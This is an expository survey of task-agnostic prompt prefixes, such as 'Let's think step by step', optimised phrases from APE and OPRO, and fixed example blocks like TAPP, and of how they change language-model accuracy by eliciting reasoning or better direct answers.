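# Task-Agnostic Prefixes That Make Language Models Reason Before Answering

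## What a task-agnostic prefix is and how it can change an answer

A task-agnostic prefix is a fixed piece of text that a user or developer adds to every prompt a language model receives, whatever the task. It may be a short phrase, such as "think step by step", or a set of solved examples that runs to a page or more. The prefix does not change the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, but it can change the model's answers a good deal, often because the model writes out some reasoning before it answers. The size of that change bears on the broader question of how much a model can do that its ordinary answers do not show.

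### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text, so the model's earlier output becomes part of its input. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argue in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that if the first token after a question must give the answer, the model has to compute that answer in a single pass through the network. Each token written before the answer adds a pass, and the text can hold partial results.

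Three kinds of model matter here. A base model has been trained only to predict text. If asked to translate a French sentence, it may continue with another French sentence, because its probabilities cover all the ways any writer might have continued the text. An instruction-tuned model has been further trained to follow instructions, so it usually attempts the task. A reasoning model has been trained, mostly by reinforcement learning (which strengthens outputs that earn a reward), to write long reasoning before it answers. Recent reasoning models put this reasoning between special markers, as *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes, so software can separate it from the answer. A cue that asks for reasoning has less to change in a model that already reasons by default.

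### Where the added text can stand

The table below shows the three places where a generic text can go. The text, "Let's work in small steps", is in bold, and the rest of the prompt stays the same.

| Place of the added text | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Before the instruction | **Let's work in small steps.** Solve the problem and give a number. A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left? Answer: |
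| After the question | Solve the problem and give a number. A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left? **Let's work in small steps.** Answer: |
| At the opening of the answer | Solve the problem and give a number. A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left? Answer: **Let's work in small steps.** |

Only the text in the top row is a prefix to the instruction. In the bottom row, the model has to continue an answer whose first sentence is already written, which influences it somewhat differently. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the same three places in their search for better prompts. They used the start of the answer only with base models, which they prompted with question-answer pairs.

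The best-known reasoning cue, "Let's think step by step", became famous through a template in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) that prints the question and then opens the answer with the cue. The paper calls the method task-agnostic, which is accurate in that the wording stays the same for every task. However, the cue is not strictly a prefix, because it follows the question. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Task-Agnostic Prefix Prompt for Instruction Following* (Ye, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) used a strict prefix, a fixed block of examples placed before every instruction.

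Results for a prefix in one position may not hold in another, and published numbers seldom show whether they do. Yang and colleagues, for instance, report results with the step-by-step phrase at the start of the answer for a base model and before the question for an instruction-tuned one. Because both the position and the model changed, the difference between the two scores can't be attributed to either one alone.

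### Three routes from the prefix to the answer

Write m for the prefix, q for the question with its instruction, r for the intermediate text and y for the answer. Then

p(y | m, q) = Σ_r p(r | m, q) × p(y | m, q, r)

The sum runs over every text the model might write before its answer, including no text at all. The formula is the law of total probability, applied in the order in which the model writes. *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu, et al., 2022) gives nearly the same formula, with the prompt's examples in place of m. There are far too many possible texts to compute the whole sum, so researchers approximate it with the single most likely r, or they sample several and keep the most common answer.

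Zhou, Liu and colleagues apply the same sum to reasoning models in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025). The intermediate text in these models can run to thousands of tokens. They point out that the total differs from the probability of an answer without thinking. Direct answering is only the term of the sum in which r is empty.

The prefix appears in both factors on the right, which gives it three ways to act:

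- It can make relevant reasoning more likely, meaning intermediate text whose content bears on the question. This works through p(r | m, q).
- It can change how the model uses the reasoning once it is there. A prefix that tells the model to copy its last computed value into the answer would do this, through p(y | m, q, r) with a relevant r.
- It can change the answer directly, with r empty or beside the point. A prefix that fixes the answer's format, or tilts the model towards one option, needs no reasoning to have an effect.

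Causal mediation analysis is a standard statistical method for separating such routes. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies it to language models, treating the reasoning as the mediator. The direct effect is how much the answer changes when the input changes but the reasoning stays fixed, and the indirect effect is how much it changes because the reasoning changes. The experiment changed the problem, not the prompt's fixed wording, but the same definitions apply to a prefix. If a prefix makes the model produce relevant reasoning more often, the resulting change in the answer is part of the indirect effect. Changes in how the model uses the reasoning, or in the answer itself, are part of the direct effect.

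The same inserted text can affect an answer both through the written reasoning and independently of it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measured both effects for a hint in the prompt that pointed to a particular answer. Part of the hint's effect passed through the reasoning even where the reasoning never mentioned the hint, so checking the text for an explicit mention would have missed it.

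### A worked example

Take an invented model that answers a certain question correctly with probability 0.8 when it writes relevant reasoning and 0.2 when it does not. Left alone, it writes relevant reasoning one time in ten. Its accuracy is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

Now a prefix raises the chance of relevant reasoning to 0.9 and does nothing else:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Accuracy has nearly tripled because the model reasons more often. The cue adds no knowledge and does not make the model better at using its reasoning. The gain of 0.48 is the increase in the chance of reasoning (0.8) times the advantage that reasoning confers (0.6), so it is small if either number is small. A model that already reasons nine times in ten can gain at most 0.06 from a cue that makes it always reason, and a cue gains nothing on a question where reasoning confers no advantage.

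A prefix could also produce the same total without making relevant reasoning more likely. If it left the chance of relevant reasoning at 0.1 but raised accuracy without reasoning from 0.2 to about 0.73, the result would again be 0.74. Better use of the reasoning could not produce this result alone, because even perfect use would give only 0.28 if relevant reasoning still appeared one time in ten. Finding out how a real prefix changed the result requires looking at the intermediate text and, ideally, holding it fixed while changing the prefix.

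This arithmetic can also mislead when applied to a whole benchmark, because a model may reason unprompted mostly on questions suited to reasoning. Its accuracy on those questions would then overstate how well it does on questions where it reasons only because of the prefix.

Experimenters also need to take care with the starting chance of reasoning, which they tend to assume is zero. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons between reasoning and direct answers. In 16 of them, the prompt asked for the answer alone, but nothing stopped the model from reasoning in writing. They then built a stricter baseline by beginning the answer for the model and cutting it off after a few words. When asked to reason, the most accurate of their 36 models, a commercial one with its reasoning mode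 off, gained 2.7 points over the loose baseline and 16.0 points over the strict one. The model was therefore already getting most of the benefit of reasoning in the loose baseline.

Reasoning can improve an answer even when it brings in no new information. *Why think step by step?* (2023) proves this for a simplified setting in which the training data are local, meaning that the model sees only neighbouring variables together. Suppose some texts mention A with B and others mention B with C, but none mention A with C. A model trained on these texts estimates the link from A to C with less bias when it reasons through B than when it answers directly. The weights already hold both links, but answering directly does not combine them. Real training data are messier, so the theorem shows one way reasoning can help, but not how much of the practical benefit arises this way.

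### What a model can do and what it does

The invented model had a skill that it mostly failed to show. Latent knowledge is information or skill stored in a model's weights that its default answers do not show. Elicited behaviour is what the model does under a particular prompt and sampling method. Testers observe only elicited behaviour and have to infer latent knowledge, although for single facts they can separately check whether the model reproduces the fact in a context like the one where it learned it.

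Reynolds and McDonell gave an early demonstration of the gap. They had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, translate sentences from French to English and scored the output by its overlap with reference translations. On the larger of the two versions they tried, OpenAI's own prompt scored 18.7 without examples and 27.9 with ten solved examples. A bare layout with the two language names, each followed by a colon, scored 33.3 with no examples. Adding one example lowered its score to 27.6. They concluded that examples often indicate which of its learned tasks the model should perform, and teach it little. The bare layout contained no information about French, so it can hardly have taught the model the language. However, they tested only one language pair, and on the smaller version the bare layout scored slightly below the prompt with ten examples.

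Sampling many times is another way to find answers other than the default one. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent sample is correct with probability 0.02, the probability that all 100 samples fail is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so pass@100 is about 87%. A tester who looked at only one answer would probably have concluded that the model couldn't solve the problem.

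Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made the measure standard practice for programming problems. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. Since the true chance per sample is unknown, they drew n samples for each problem (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones and averaged this quantity over problems:

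pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible k-sample draws that contain no correct answer. Putting the observed success rate into the formula for a known probability gives an estimate that is too low on average.

Researchers now widely use pass@k to measure what a model could reach. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) treats a high value as a sign that correct reasoning lies within the model's sampling range, where reinforcement learning can find and strengthen it. But blind guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options gives a pass@10 of about 94%, so a high score is weak evidence of knowledge when there are few possible answers. Matching a model's pass@k in practice also requires a way to recognise the correct sample. Chen and colleagues found that a version of Codex with extra training solved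 77.5% of problems when they used the tests to select from 100 samples, but 44.5% when they selected the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability.

Single-sample accuracy and pass@k can move in opposite directions. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after the usual fine-tuning on solutions raised pass@1 on grade-school maths problems but lowered pass@32. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model raised both. Tests of a prefix should also measure both. Without a prefix, the invented model had a 0.26 probability of answering correctly in each sample, so its pass@10 was already about 95%. The prefix made the model usually give an answer that it could already reach.

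### The idea before May 2022

In 2020, some GPT-3 users posted dialogues in which they talked the model through a maths problem one step at a time, a few of them using the text game AI Dungeon. A person had to steer each conversation. Reynolds and McDonell later proposed using a fixed phrase instead, and placed "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" after the question. Their evidence was a handful of printed examples. In one, the model had to find f(f(3)) for f(x) = x × x. With the phrase, it produced relevant reasoning and correctly found that f(3) is 9, but its final answer was 27 instead of 81. Reynolds and McDonell thought that task-agnostic prompts were often much less effective than prompts written for the task.

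*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) gave the name "scratchpad" to intermediate text in which a model writes out each step of a calculation, and measured its effect. On evaluating polynomials, a model with 137 billion parameters went from 8.8% correct to 20.1% when the four examples in its prompt showed the steps. A smaller model went from 31.8% to 50.7% when it was trained on such steps. But the method lowered accuracy when there were only 374 programming tasks to train on. A model that wrote out every step of a program's execution then predicted the output correctly 5% of the time, against 10% for one that answered directly. A later survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), distinguishes scratchpads from ordinary written reasoning because a scratchpad works as a memory, from which the model looks up and reuses earlier results in later steps.

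In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) moved from formal calculation to everyday language, without changing the models' weights. They put worked examples before the question, each with its reasoning written out in sentences, which they called a chain of thought. On grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of the largest models more than doubled. The gains appeared only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought and did worse than with examples that left out the reasoning. In terms of the formula, the examples made reasoning likely in these smaller models, but they could not yet reason well enough to benefit from it.

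These examples were close to a task-agnostic prefix, at least within arithmetic, because the same eight were used for four of the five maths benchmarks. Someone still had to write separate examples for the commonsense and symbolic tasks. In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with a single phrase and measured its effect.

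## Single phrases that start step-by-step reasoning

Kojima and colleagues' method needs no solved examples, but it needs two prompts, one to get the reasoning and another to get an answer that a program can score. In one of their arithmetic questions, the model must work out how long Megan's sweets will last if she has 11 from neighbours and 5 from her older sister and eats 8 a day.

1. The question goes into the template "Q: [X]. A: [T]", with the question in place of X and "Let's think step by step." in place of T.
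2. The model continues from there, always taking the most probable next token, usually for at most 128 tokens. Here it added 11 and 5 to get 16, and concluded that the sweets would last two days.
3. A second prompt repeats all of this text and adds the beginning of a conclusion. For a numerical question, the added words are "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". For a question with five options, they are "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is".
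4. A short program keeps the first number, capital letter, or "yes" or "no" in the model's reply. If the reply is "probably 375 and 376", the program records 375.

The first prompt is the same for every task, but the second depends on the format of the answer, so the user has to know in advance whether to expect a number, a letter, or a yes or no.

For the comparison without the cue, Kojima and colleagues put an answer opening such as "The answer (arabic numerals) is" straight after the question. This left the model no room to reason first, and its answer in the Megan example was three days. The setup is close to the strict baseline that Ariel and colleagues built in 2026, so unprompted reasoning in the baseline probably didn't hide much of the cue's effect.

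### What the cue achieved in 2022

Most of the experiments used text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. The cue raised its accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of 600 multi-step word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of grade-school maths problems. Eight examples with worked reasoning did better, at 93.0% and 48.7% respectively, but eight examples with only the answers reached just 33.8% and 15.6%. The generic five-word cue thus produced most of the improvement that hand-written reasoning did.

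The gains were large on problems that took several steps. On two sets of simpler arithmetic problems, one score rose by 3.4 points and the other fell by 2.6. Accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, which includes questions such as where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The formula in the previous section predicts roughly this result for questions where reasoning doesn't help.

An average gain can also hide losses on individual questions. The cue raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%. The model solved 35.3% of the problems only with the cue and 4.8% only without it. Some of those losses had little to do with reasoning, because the cue occasionally made the model print blank lines.

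Small models gained almost nothing from the cue. Three versions of GPT-3 with between 0.3 and 6.7 billion parameters scored 1.3% to 2.0% on MultiArith without it, and 1.7% to 2.3% with it. Outputs from these and other small models suggest that the cue changed the form of the text but didn't make relevant reasoning likely. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, answered one question with "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on past 20, and wrote nothing after any of the labels. GPT-2 repeated a single sentence about cupcakes.

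How well the cue worked probably depended on more than model size. The largest GPT-3 model scored 19.0% with the cue, while two instruction-tuned versions scored 47.8% and 78.7%. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the tuned versions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training. These models are long out of date, and many current ones reason without a cue.

### Sixteen phrases on one dataset

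Kojima and colleagues tested whether any extra sentence would help, whatever its content, by running 16 phrases from three classes on MultiArith with text-davinci-002. Without a phrase, the model scored 17.7%.

| Class | Phrases | Range of accuracy | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 9 | 45.7% to 78.7% | "Let's think step by step." | "The answer is after the proof." |
| Misleading | 4 | 9.3% to 18.8% | "Don't think. Just feel." | "By using the fact that the earth is round," |
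| Irrelevant | 3 | 13.1% to 17.5% | "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | "It's a beautiful day." |

The worst instructive phrase beat the best of the other phrases by 27 points, so the gain can't come merely from adding words. Including the words "step by step" isn't enough either. With a misleading phrase that combined those words with an instruction to reach an incorrect answer, the model scored 18.7%. Given that phrase with the problem about Megan's sweets, the model wrote out some steps, labelled its own result incorrect and gave four days as its final answer.

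Within the instructive class, wording made a large difference. "Let's think" reached only 57.5%, while "First," reached 77.3%. With 600 questions, the standard error at that score is about 1.7 points, so "First," is hardly distinguishable from the top-scoring phrase, "Let's think step by step." Reynolds and McDonell's 2021 phrase about splitting the problem into steps was nearly as good, at 72.2%.

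The comparison covers one model and one dataset, so the phrases may rank differently on others. It also gives little evidence about whether extra computation alone would help, because the irrelevant phrases added only a few words to the prompt and didn't make the model write at length. Tests with filler tokens address that question separately.

Some of the low scores also include answers that were correct by chance. After the remark about the restaurant, the model wrote that Megan's sweets would last 2.2 days. The extraction prompt turned this into 2, which counted as correct.

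### How much of the gain is answer format

Kojima and colleagues also ran most of their tests with answer prompts that didn't specify the answer format. They used "The answer is" in the baseline and "Therefore, the answer is" after the reasoning, instead of format-specific wording such as "The answer (Yes or No) is". The table gives accuracy without and with the reasoning cue for each wording.

| Dataset | Wording fitted to the format | Plain wording |
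|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 → 78.7 | 22.7 → 79.3 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 → 40.7 | 12.5 → 40.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 → 64.6 | 72.6 → 64.0 |
| StrategyQA | 12.7 → 54.8 | 54.3 → 52.3 |
| Coin Flip | 12.8 → 91.4 | 53.8 → 87.8 |
| Date Understanding | 49.3 → 67.5 | 33.6 → 61.8 |

StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated facts to answer. The cue appears to add 42 points with the fitted wording, but this gain came from a bad baseline. With the plain wording, the model scored 54.3% without any reasoning, and the cue lowered its score by 2 points.

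In Coin Flip, a coin starts heads up, four people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. Reasoning still helped a good deal, but changing a few words shrinks the gain from 78.6 points to 34.0. The original baseline score of 12.8% is far below what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question, so most of the baseline replies probably contained no yes or no that the program could read.

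The two arithmetic gains fell much less, from 61.0 to 56.6 points and from 30.3 to 28.0. On Date Understanding, plain wording instead made the gain larger, because it lowered the score without reasoning by almost 16 points. A comparison that uses a single extraction wording can therefore overstate or understate the gain, and the safest course is to use the wording that gives the baseline its highest score.

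### Where the reasoning went wrong

Kojima and colleagues read samples of the model's output to see how it responded to the cue. The reasoning was sound in 94% of 50 correct answers on MultiArith. Several faults recurred in the 50 wrong answers they examined.

The model sometimes restated the question without reasoning. When told that 12 people were queuing, 10 left and 15 more arrived, it repeated these facts and answered that 15 people were in the queue. In a tenth of the wrong answers, it took one unnecessary step. When asked what a group of 15 would pay if 8 of them were children who ate free and adults paid $5, it correctly found that the seven adults would pay $35, but then added the 8 children and answered $43. This mistake made up 2.4% of the errors when the prompt included worked examples, perhaps because the examples also show the model where to stop.

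The model also had trouble choosing a single option on commonsense questions. Asked what is necessary for getting in shape, it reasoned that exercise, diet and sleep all matter, and answered "B, C, and D". The program kept the first letter, which happened to be right. Of 50 correct answers on CommonsenseQA, 22% followed faulty reasoning, mostly of this kind, so the model's score with the cue probably overstates how well it reasons. On the question about the toy car, the model chose the child's room when it answered directly, but with the cue it reasoned that a child's room is in a house and chose "house".

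### Letting a model search for the phrase

The large spread among the instructive phrases suggested that better ones might exist. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, automated the search with a method called Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE. It has three stages:

- **Propose.** A language model reads a few inputs with their correct outputs and writes instructions that might have produced them, 50 by default.
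- **Score.** The target model tries each instruction on a random part of the training examples. The score is the share of correct answers or the log probability of the correct answer.
- **Select.** The best candidates go through to further rounds on more examples. The model can also write variations on them, though this added little.

Zhou and colleagues changed the score when they searched for a reasoning cue. They collected reasoning that text-davinci-002 had written after "Let's think step by step", discarded every case with a wrong answer, and looked for a phrase beginning with "Let's" that made the remaining text as probable as possible. In the notation of the previous section, the search chose the m that gave the highest values of log p(r | m, q) over the retained reasoning, so it directly optimized the first factor of the formula, the chance that the model writes good reasoning. Because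 the retained reasoning had all come from the old phrase, the search was unlikely to find a cue that starts a different kind of reasoning.

The winning phrase began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and ended by giving the purpose, which was to make sure that the answer is correct. On MultiArith, accuracy was 82.0% with this phrase, compared with 78.7% for the original cue. On GSM8K, it was 43.0%, compared with 40.7%. These gains are small compared with the 61 points the original cue had added on MultiArith, and the new phrase did better than the original cue on only 6 of the 12 tasks.

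A search of this kind can also select instructions that exploit flaws in the scoring. On a task that asked for a rhyming word, four of the five instructions that survived selection told the model to return the same word, for example with a capital letter. The scoring accepted a word as a rhyme for itself, so these instructions scored 99% or 100%, while one that asked for an actual rhyme scored 55%. When genuine rhymes were added to the prompt as examples, one of the instructions that had scored 100% fell to 3%.

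In OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), Yang and colleagues kept the same basic loop but gave the proposing model the scores of earlier phrases. At each step, its prompt contains the 20 best phrases so far, sorted from worst to best with their scores, along with three sample problems, and the model generates eight new phrases. A second model, the scorer, answers the training problems using each new phrase, and the results go into the next prompt. For GSM8K, they used 3.5% of the training set, or about 260 problems, and ran up to 200 steps.

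The table shows GSM8K test accuracy for two Google scorers, PaLM 2-L and text-bison. The phrase comes at the start of the answer for PaLM 2-L, a base model, and before the question for text-bison, which is instruction-tuned.

| Phrase | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| "Let's solve the problem." | 60.8 | 59.1 |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| The phrase from APE | 58.8 | 65.6 |
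| Best phrase from OPRO | 80.2 | 68.5 (after the question) |

The best phrase for PaLM 2-L was the now well-known "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." The words about breathing were probably not essential, since "Break this down." reached 79.9%. Yang and colleagues reported the phrase with the highest test accuracy from each search, so the top scores are probably slightly too high.

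The phrase from APE beat the original cue on text-davinci-002 but scored 13 points lower than it on PaLM 2-L. Small changes in wording could matter just as much. On the same model, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." scored 49.4%, more than 20 points below the original cue.

### Whether a tuned phrase is still task-agnostic

A phrase tuned on one task is still task-agnostic in the literal sense if it is then used unchanged on every task. Whether it helps on the other tasks has to be tested, because its score on that one task can't establish this.

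OPRO's phrases carried over to related problems. With PaLM 2-L, the deep-breath phrase scored 95.3% on MultiArith, against 85.7% for the original cue, and 54.3% against 44.9% on AQuA, a set of algebra questions. But these are all maths problems. For 23 varied tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, Yang and colleagues searched for a separate phrase for each task. With PaLM 2-L, these phrases beat "Let's think step by step" by more than 5 points on 19 of the tasks.

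Many of those phrases would make no sense on another task, and some don't ask for reasoning at all. The best one for recommending films opens the answer by claiming that an analysis of genre, plot and cast is already complete, then introduces the chosen film. It scored 90.8%, and "The best film:" scored 88.4%. Both lead straight to an answer, so they probably didn't help by improving the written reasoning. A search that rewards only accuracy can select phrases like these because it doesn't check whether the model reasons before answering.

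Zhou and colleagues found that tuned instructions often fail to carry over between models too. Instructions tuned on InstructGPT worked much worse on the original GPT-3, and vice versa.

Later work has tried to optimise the system prompt for generality. A developer places this text in its own slot ahead of the user's messages, and it usually stays the same across conversations, which makes it a task-agnostic prefix in the strict sense. Choi, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning*, looked for a system prompt that works across many tasks and many phrasings of the user's request. Their method, MetaSPO, alternates between two loops. The inner loop improves the user prompt for each task while the system prompt stays fixed. The outer loop gathers wrong answers from all the tasks, has a language model diagnose them and write nine new system prompts, and keeps the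 one that does best across tasks.

MetaSPO tuned a single prompt on four tasks from each of five domains. On 14 other tasks, with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, that prompt averaged 41.4, compared with 32.2 for "You are a helpful assistant." and 33.2 for a system prompt with the step-by-step cue.

Although the optimised prompt was fixed and general in its wording, about four fifths of its average advantage over the step-by-step cue came from three tasks that asked for the sentiment of customer reviews. Scores on those tasks rose from between 25 and 40 to between 61 and 67. On the three reasoning tasks, the optimised prompt led by little more than one point on average. On the two tasks that test whether an answer stays true to a supplied text, it did worse than the plain assistant prompt, scoring 9.5 against 15.1 on one and 7.7 against 11.6 on the other. Separate prompts for each domain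 did better overall, averaging 44.5.

Transfer between models looked more promising than it had with APE. Choi and colleagues applied the domain prompts tuned on the small Llama model to three other models, testing on reviews and reasoning. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rose from 55.9 to 70.1, slightly more than with prompts tuned on that model itself. GPT-4o mini rose only from 77.2 to 78.3, and the step-by-step cue lowered its score to 75.9.

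A more recent test found no advantage for Choi and colleagues' global prompt over a hand-written one built around "think step by step". In *SePO*, Tao, Wu and Wong (2026) ran the published global prompt on DeepSeek-V3.2, adding a task description and format rules for each of five benchmarks, which included competition maths, graduate-level science and programming. It averaged 71.3%, against 71.9% for the hand-written prompt. They didn't report a run without any cue, so the result doesn't show whether either prompt helped this model.

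Their own method averaged 76.4%, but it writes a different prompt for each benchmark. They tried to generalize the skill of writing prompts. A language model revises the instructions it follows when improving other prompts, practises on several tasks, and then tunes a separate prompt for each target task.

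## Fixed sets of examples placed before every instruction

A set of solved examples shows the model how to respond, rather than instructing it as a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" does. The strict prefix that Ye and colleagues used, the Task-Agnostic Prefix Prompt (TAPP), is a fixed set of such examples, but each contains only an instruction, an input and a short label, with no reasoning.

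### How the block is built

Call the block of examples M, the instruction of the current task I, and the particular input x. The model's response is then

ŷ = argmax P(y | M, I, x)

which means the y that the model considers most probable. I changes with the task and x with every question, but M stays constant. In the notation used earlier, M is the prefix m, while I and x together make up the question q.

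Ye and colleagues drew eight examples, each from a different task, from the 756 English training tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. They followed four rules:

- Every example comes from a classification task whose instruction lists the possible answers.
- No two examples share answer choices, since a model might copy a label that keeps coming up.
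- No example exceeds 256 tokens.
- Examples with fewer answer choices come first. Among those with equally many, shorter ones come first.

Within these rules, the choice was random and did not depend on the task to be solved. The work's preprint, *In-Context Instruction Learning* (2023), includes three such blocks in full. The table shows three shortened examples from one block, followed by a new task.

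| | Instruction | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Determine the speaker of the dialogue: "agent" or "customer". | I have successfully booked your ticket. | agent |
| Example 5 | Choose the simpler text: "Text one" or "Text two". | Two versions of a sentence about a retired player who became a coach | Text two |
| Example 7 | Choose the category of the question: "Entity", "Person", "Location" or one of three others. | What is the oldest building in the United States? | Location |
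| New task | Replace the question mark with a tool. | stir : spoon. cut : ? | The model has to write "scissors". |

### Gains across 119 tasks

The main test used 11,802 instances from 119 tasks in 12 categories, none of which appeared in the block. The models were versions of GPT-3, OPT, GPT-NeoX and GPT-J with 6 to 175 billion parameters. Classification and one-word answers had to match the correct answer exactly, while longer answers were scored on their overlap with a reference text.

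On average, the block raised the scores of base models by 34.58% and those of instruction-tuned models by 12.26%, relative to their scores without it. Ye and colleagues report a rise of over 50% for the 13-billion-parameter OPT, but the largest gain that *In-Context Instruction Learning* lists for this model in any category is 36.64. An average can't exceed its largest component, so the overall percentages and the category figures must be in different units, and the category figures make sense only as points. If the categories are weighted equally, the average gain is about 11.5 points for that model and 8.3 points for the largest base GPT-3.

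The effect varied widely by task and model. The most capable model in the test, text-davinci-003, gained 27.9 points on word analogies but lost slightly on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The largest OPT model moved by less than 3 points in every category. On rewriting questions, all six base models with up to 30 billion parameters lost between 13 and 27 points. A model can score well on overlap in this task by repeating its input, because the rewritten question usually resembles the original. The block of examples probably made these models repeat their input less often.

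With the block, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without it. Base GPT-3 with the block also outscored text-davinci-001, an early instruction-tuned version, without it. Fixed examples have compared less well with later instruction tuning. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL, a fixed prompt of examples that makes base models act as assistants, on several newer base models, including GPT-4's. In most cases the fine-tuned versions did better. Three examples drawn at random from a carefully curated dataset worked about as well as URIAL's own or better, so the particular examples in a good set may matter little.

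### Which parts of the examples matter

To find out why the block works, Ye and colleagues removed or corrupted parts of it and tested the largest base GPT-3 on 12 tasks, one from each category. They picked tasks on which versions of GPT-3 differed widely, so that effects would be easy to see. The full block therefore raised the model's score more on these tasks, from 29.66 to 44.24, than it did on average over all the tasks.

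| Block placed before the instruction | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 29.66 |
| Full block | 44.24 |
| Random sentences as inputs | 44.27 |
| Random words as outputs | 38.30 |
| Random text as instructions | 31.18 |
| Random text as instructions, plus a sentence with the answer choices | 38.92 |

Replacing the inputs with sentences from news articles made no difference. In one corrupted example, a sentence about people held on a $100,000 bond has the label "agent". This example can't teach a model to tell an agent from a customer, so the benefit doesn't come from learning the example tasks. Random instructions, however, removed nearly all of the gain. Restoring only the answer choices recovered about three fifths of that loss.

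Ye and colleagues infer that the model picks up a simple correspondence between the choices named in an instruction and the label that follows. Classification examples show this most clearly, which would explain why a higher share of them in the block raised the average score, even on free-text tasks. When all eight examples had the same answer choices, the score on free-text tasks fell from 58.77 to 52.32 because the model tended to write too little or copy one of the labels. The order of the examples had little effect on the average score, but the ordering rule made bad results less likely.

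The source of the examples mattered less than their form. A block that ChatGPT wrote to the same rules, with some corrections by hand, scored 43.68. Choosing the most similar examples for each target task scored 44.16, no better than the fixed block. Examples of the target task itself were far more useful, with four scoring 56.65 and eight scoring 61.71. Placing four examples from the fixed block before four from the target task scored 60.21, so the block's examples still helped when the prompt already included examples of the target task.

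### Attention to the instruction

The correspondence between choices and labels doesn't by itself explain why the block would help a model write a title or a sentence. Ye and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that the examples make the model rely more on the instruction, whatever the task, and so better predict what kind of answer the instruction calls for.

They made a preliminary check with attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes the next one. For the first token of the answer, they divided the average attention to an instruction token by the average attention to an input token, summing over all layers and attention heads. The block raised this ratio from 0.6172 to 0.6758 in the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT, measured across 500 instances from five free-text tasks.

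The change is in the predicted direction, but it is small, and an instruction token still received less attention than an input token. More attention to the instruction also need not improve the answer, since the block lowered this model's average scores on rewriting questions, correcting grammar and turning data into text. Ye and colleagues call their interpretation hypothetical, and testing it properly would require changing the attention and observing the effect on the answer.

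Two instruction-tuned models, OPT-IML and FLAN-T5, did worse with the fixed block of examples in preliminary tests. The average gain of 12.26% covers only four tuned versions of GPT-3. FLAN-T5 often copied a label from the examples. Its training had included prompts with solved examples of the task at hand, so it probably treated the block as examples of the current task. OPT-IML was already known to do worse on this benchmark as the number of examples grew, even when they came from the right task. Whether a fixed block helps therefore depends on how the model learned to use examples in training.

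### Better answers without written reasoning

Nothing in the block demonstrates reasoning, and the test left little room for it. The GPT-3 models could write at most 128 tokens and the others 64, and the output ended at the first blank line. Ye and colleagues didn't count how often the models reasoned, but the gains very probably came mainly from better direct answers. In the earlier formula, this corresponds to the prefix acting on the answer with r empty.

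In one of their selected examples, the model has to decide whether a paragraph about the Crimean War contains the answer to a question, and may reply only "True" or "False". Base GPT-3 copied the paragraph's first sentence without the block, but correctly answered "True" with it.

It is hard to tell from a case like this whether the prefix brought out knowledge the model already had. A model that used to write unusable text and now chooses randomly between two permitted labels goes from 0% to about 50% without understanding the paragraph any better. Word analogies are better evidence, because the instruction doesn't list the possible answers, so a lucky guess is unlikely. Base GPT-3 gained 20.7 points on them even though the block contained no analogies, so the model must already have had much of the required skill.

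Examples without reasoning can also stop a model from reasoning when it otherwise would. Ariel and colleagues put five maths problems with bare answers before each problem from GSM8K. Across 29 open-weight models, the share of answers that ran past 16 tokens fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Most of these long answers had contained reasoning.

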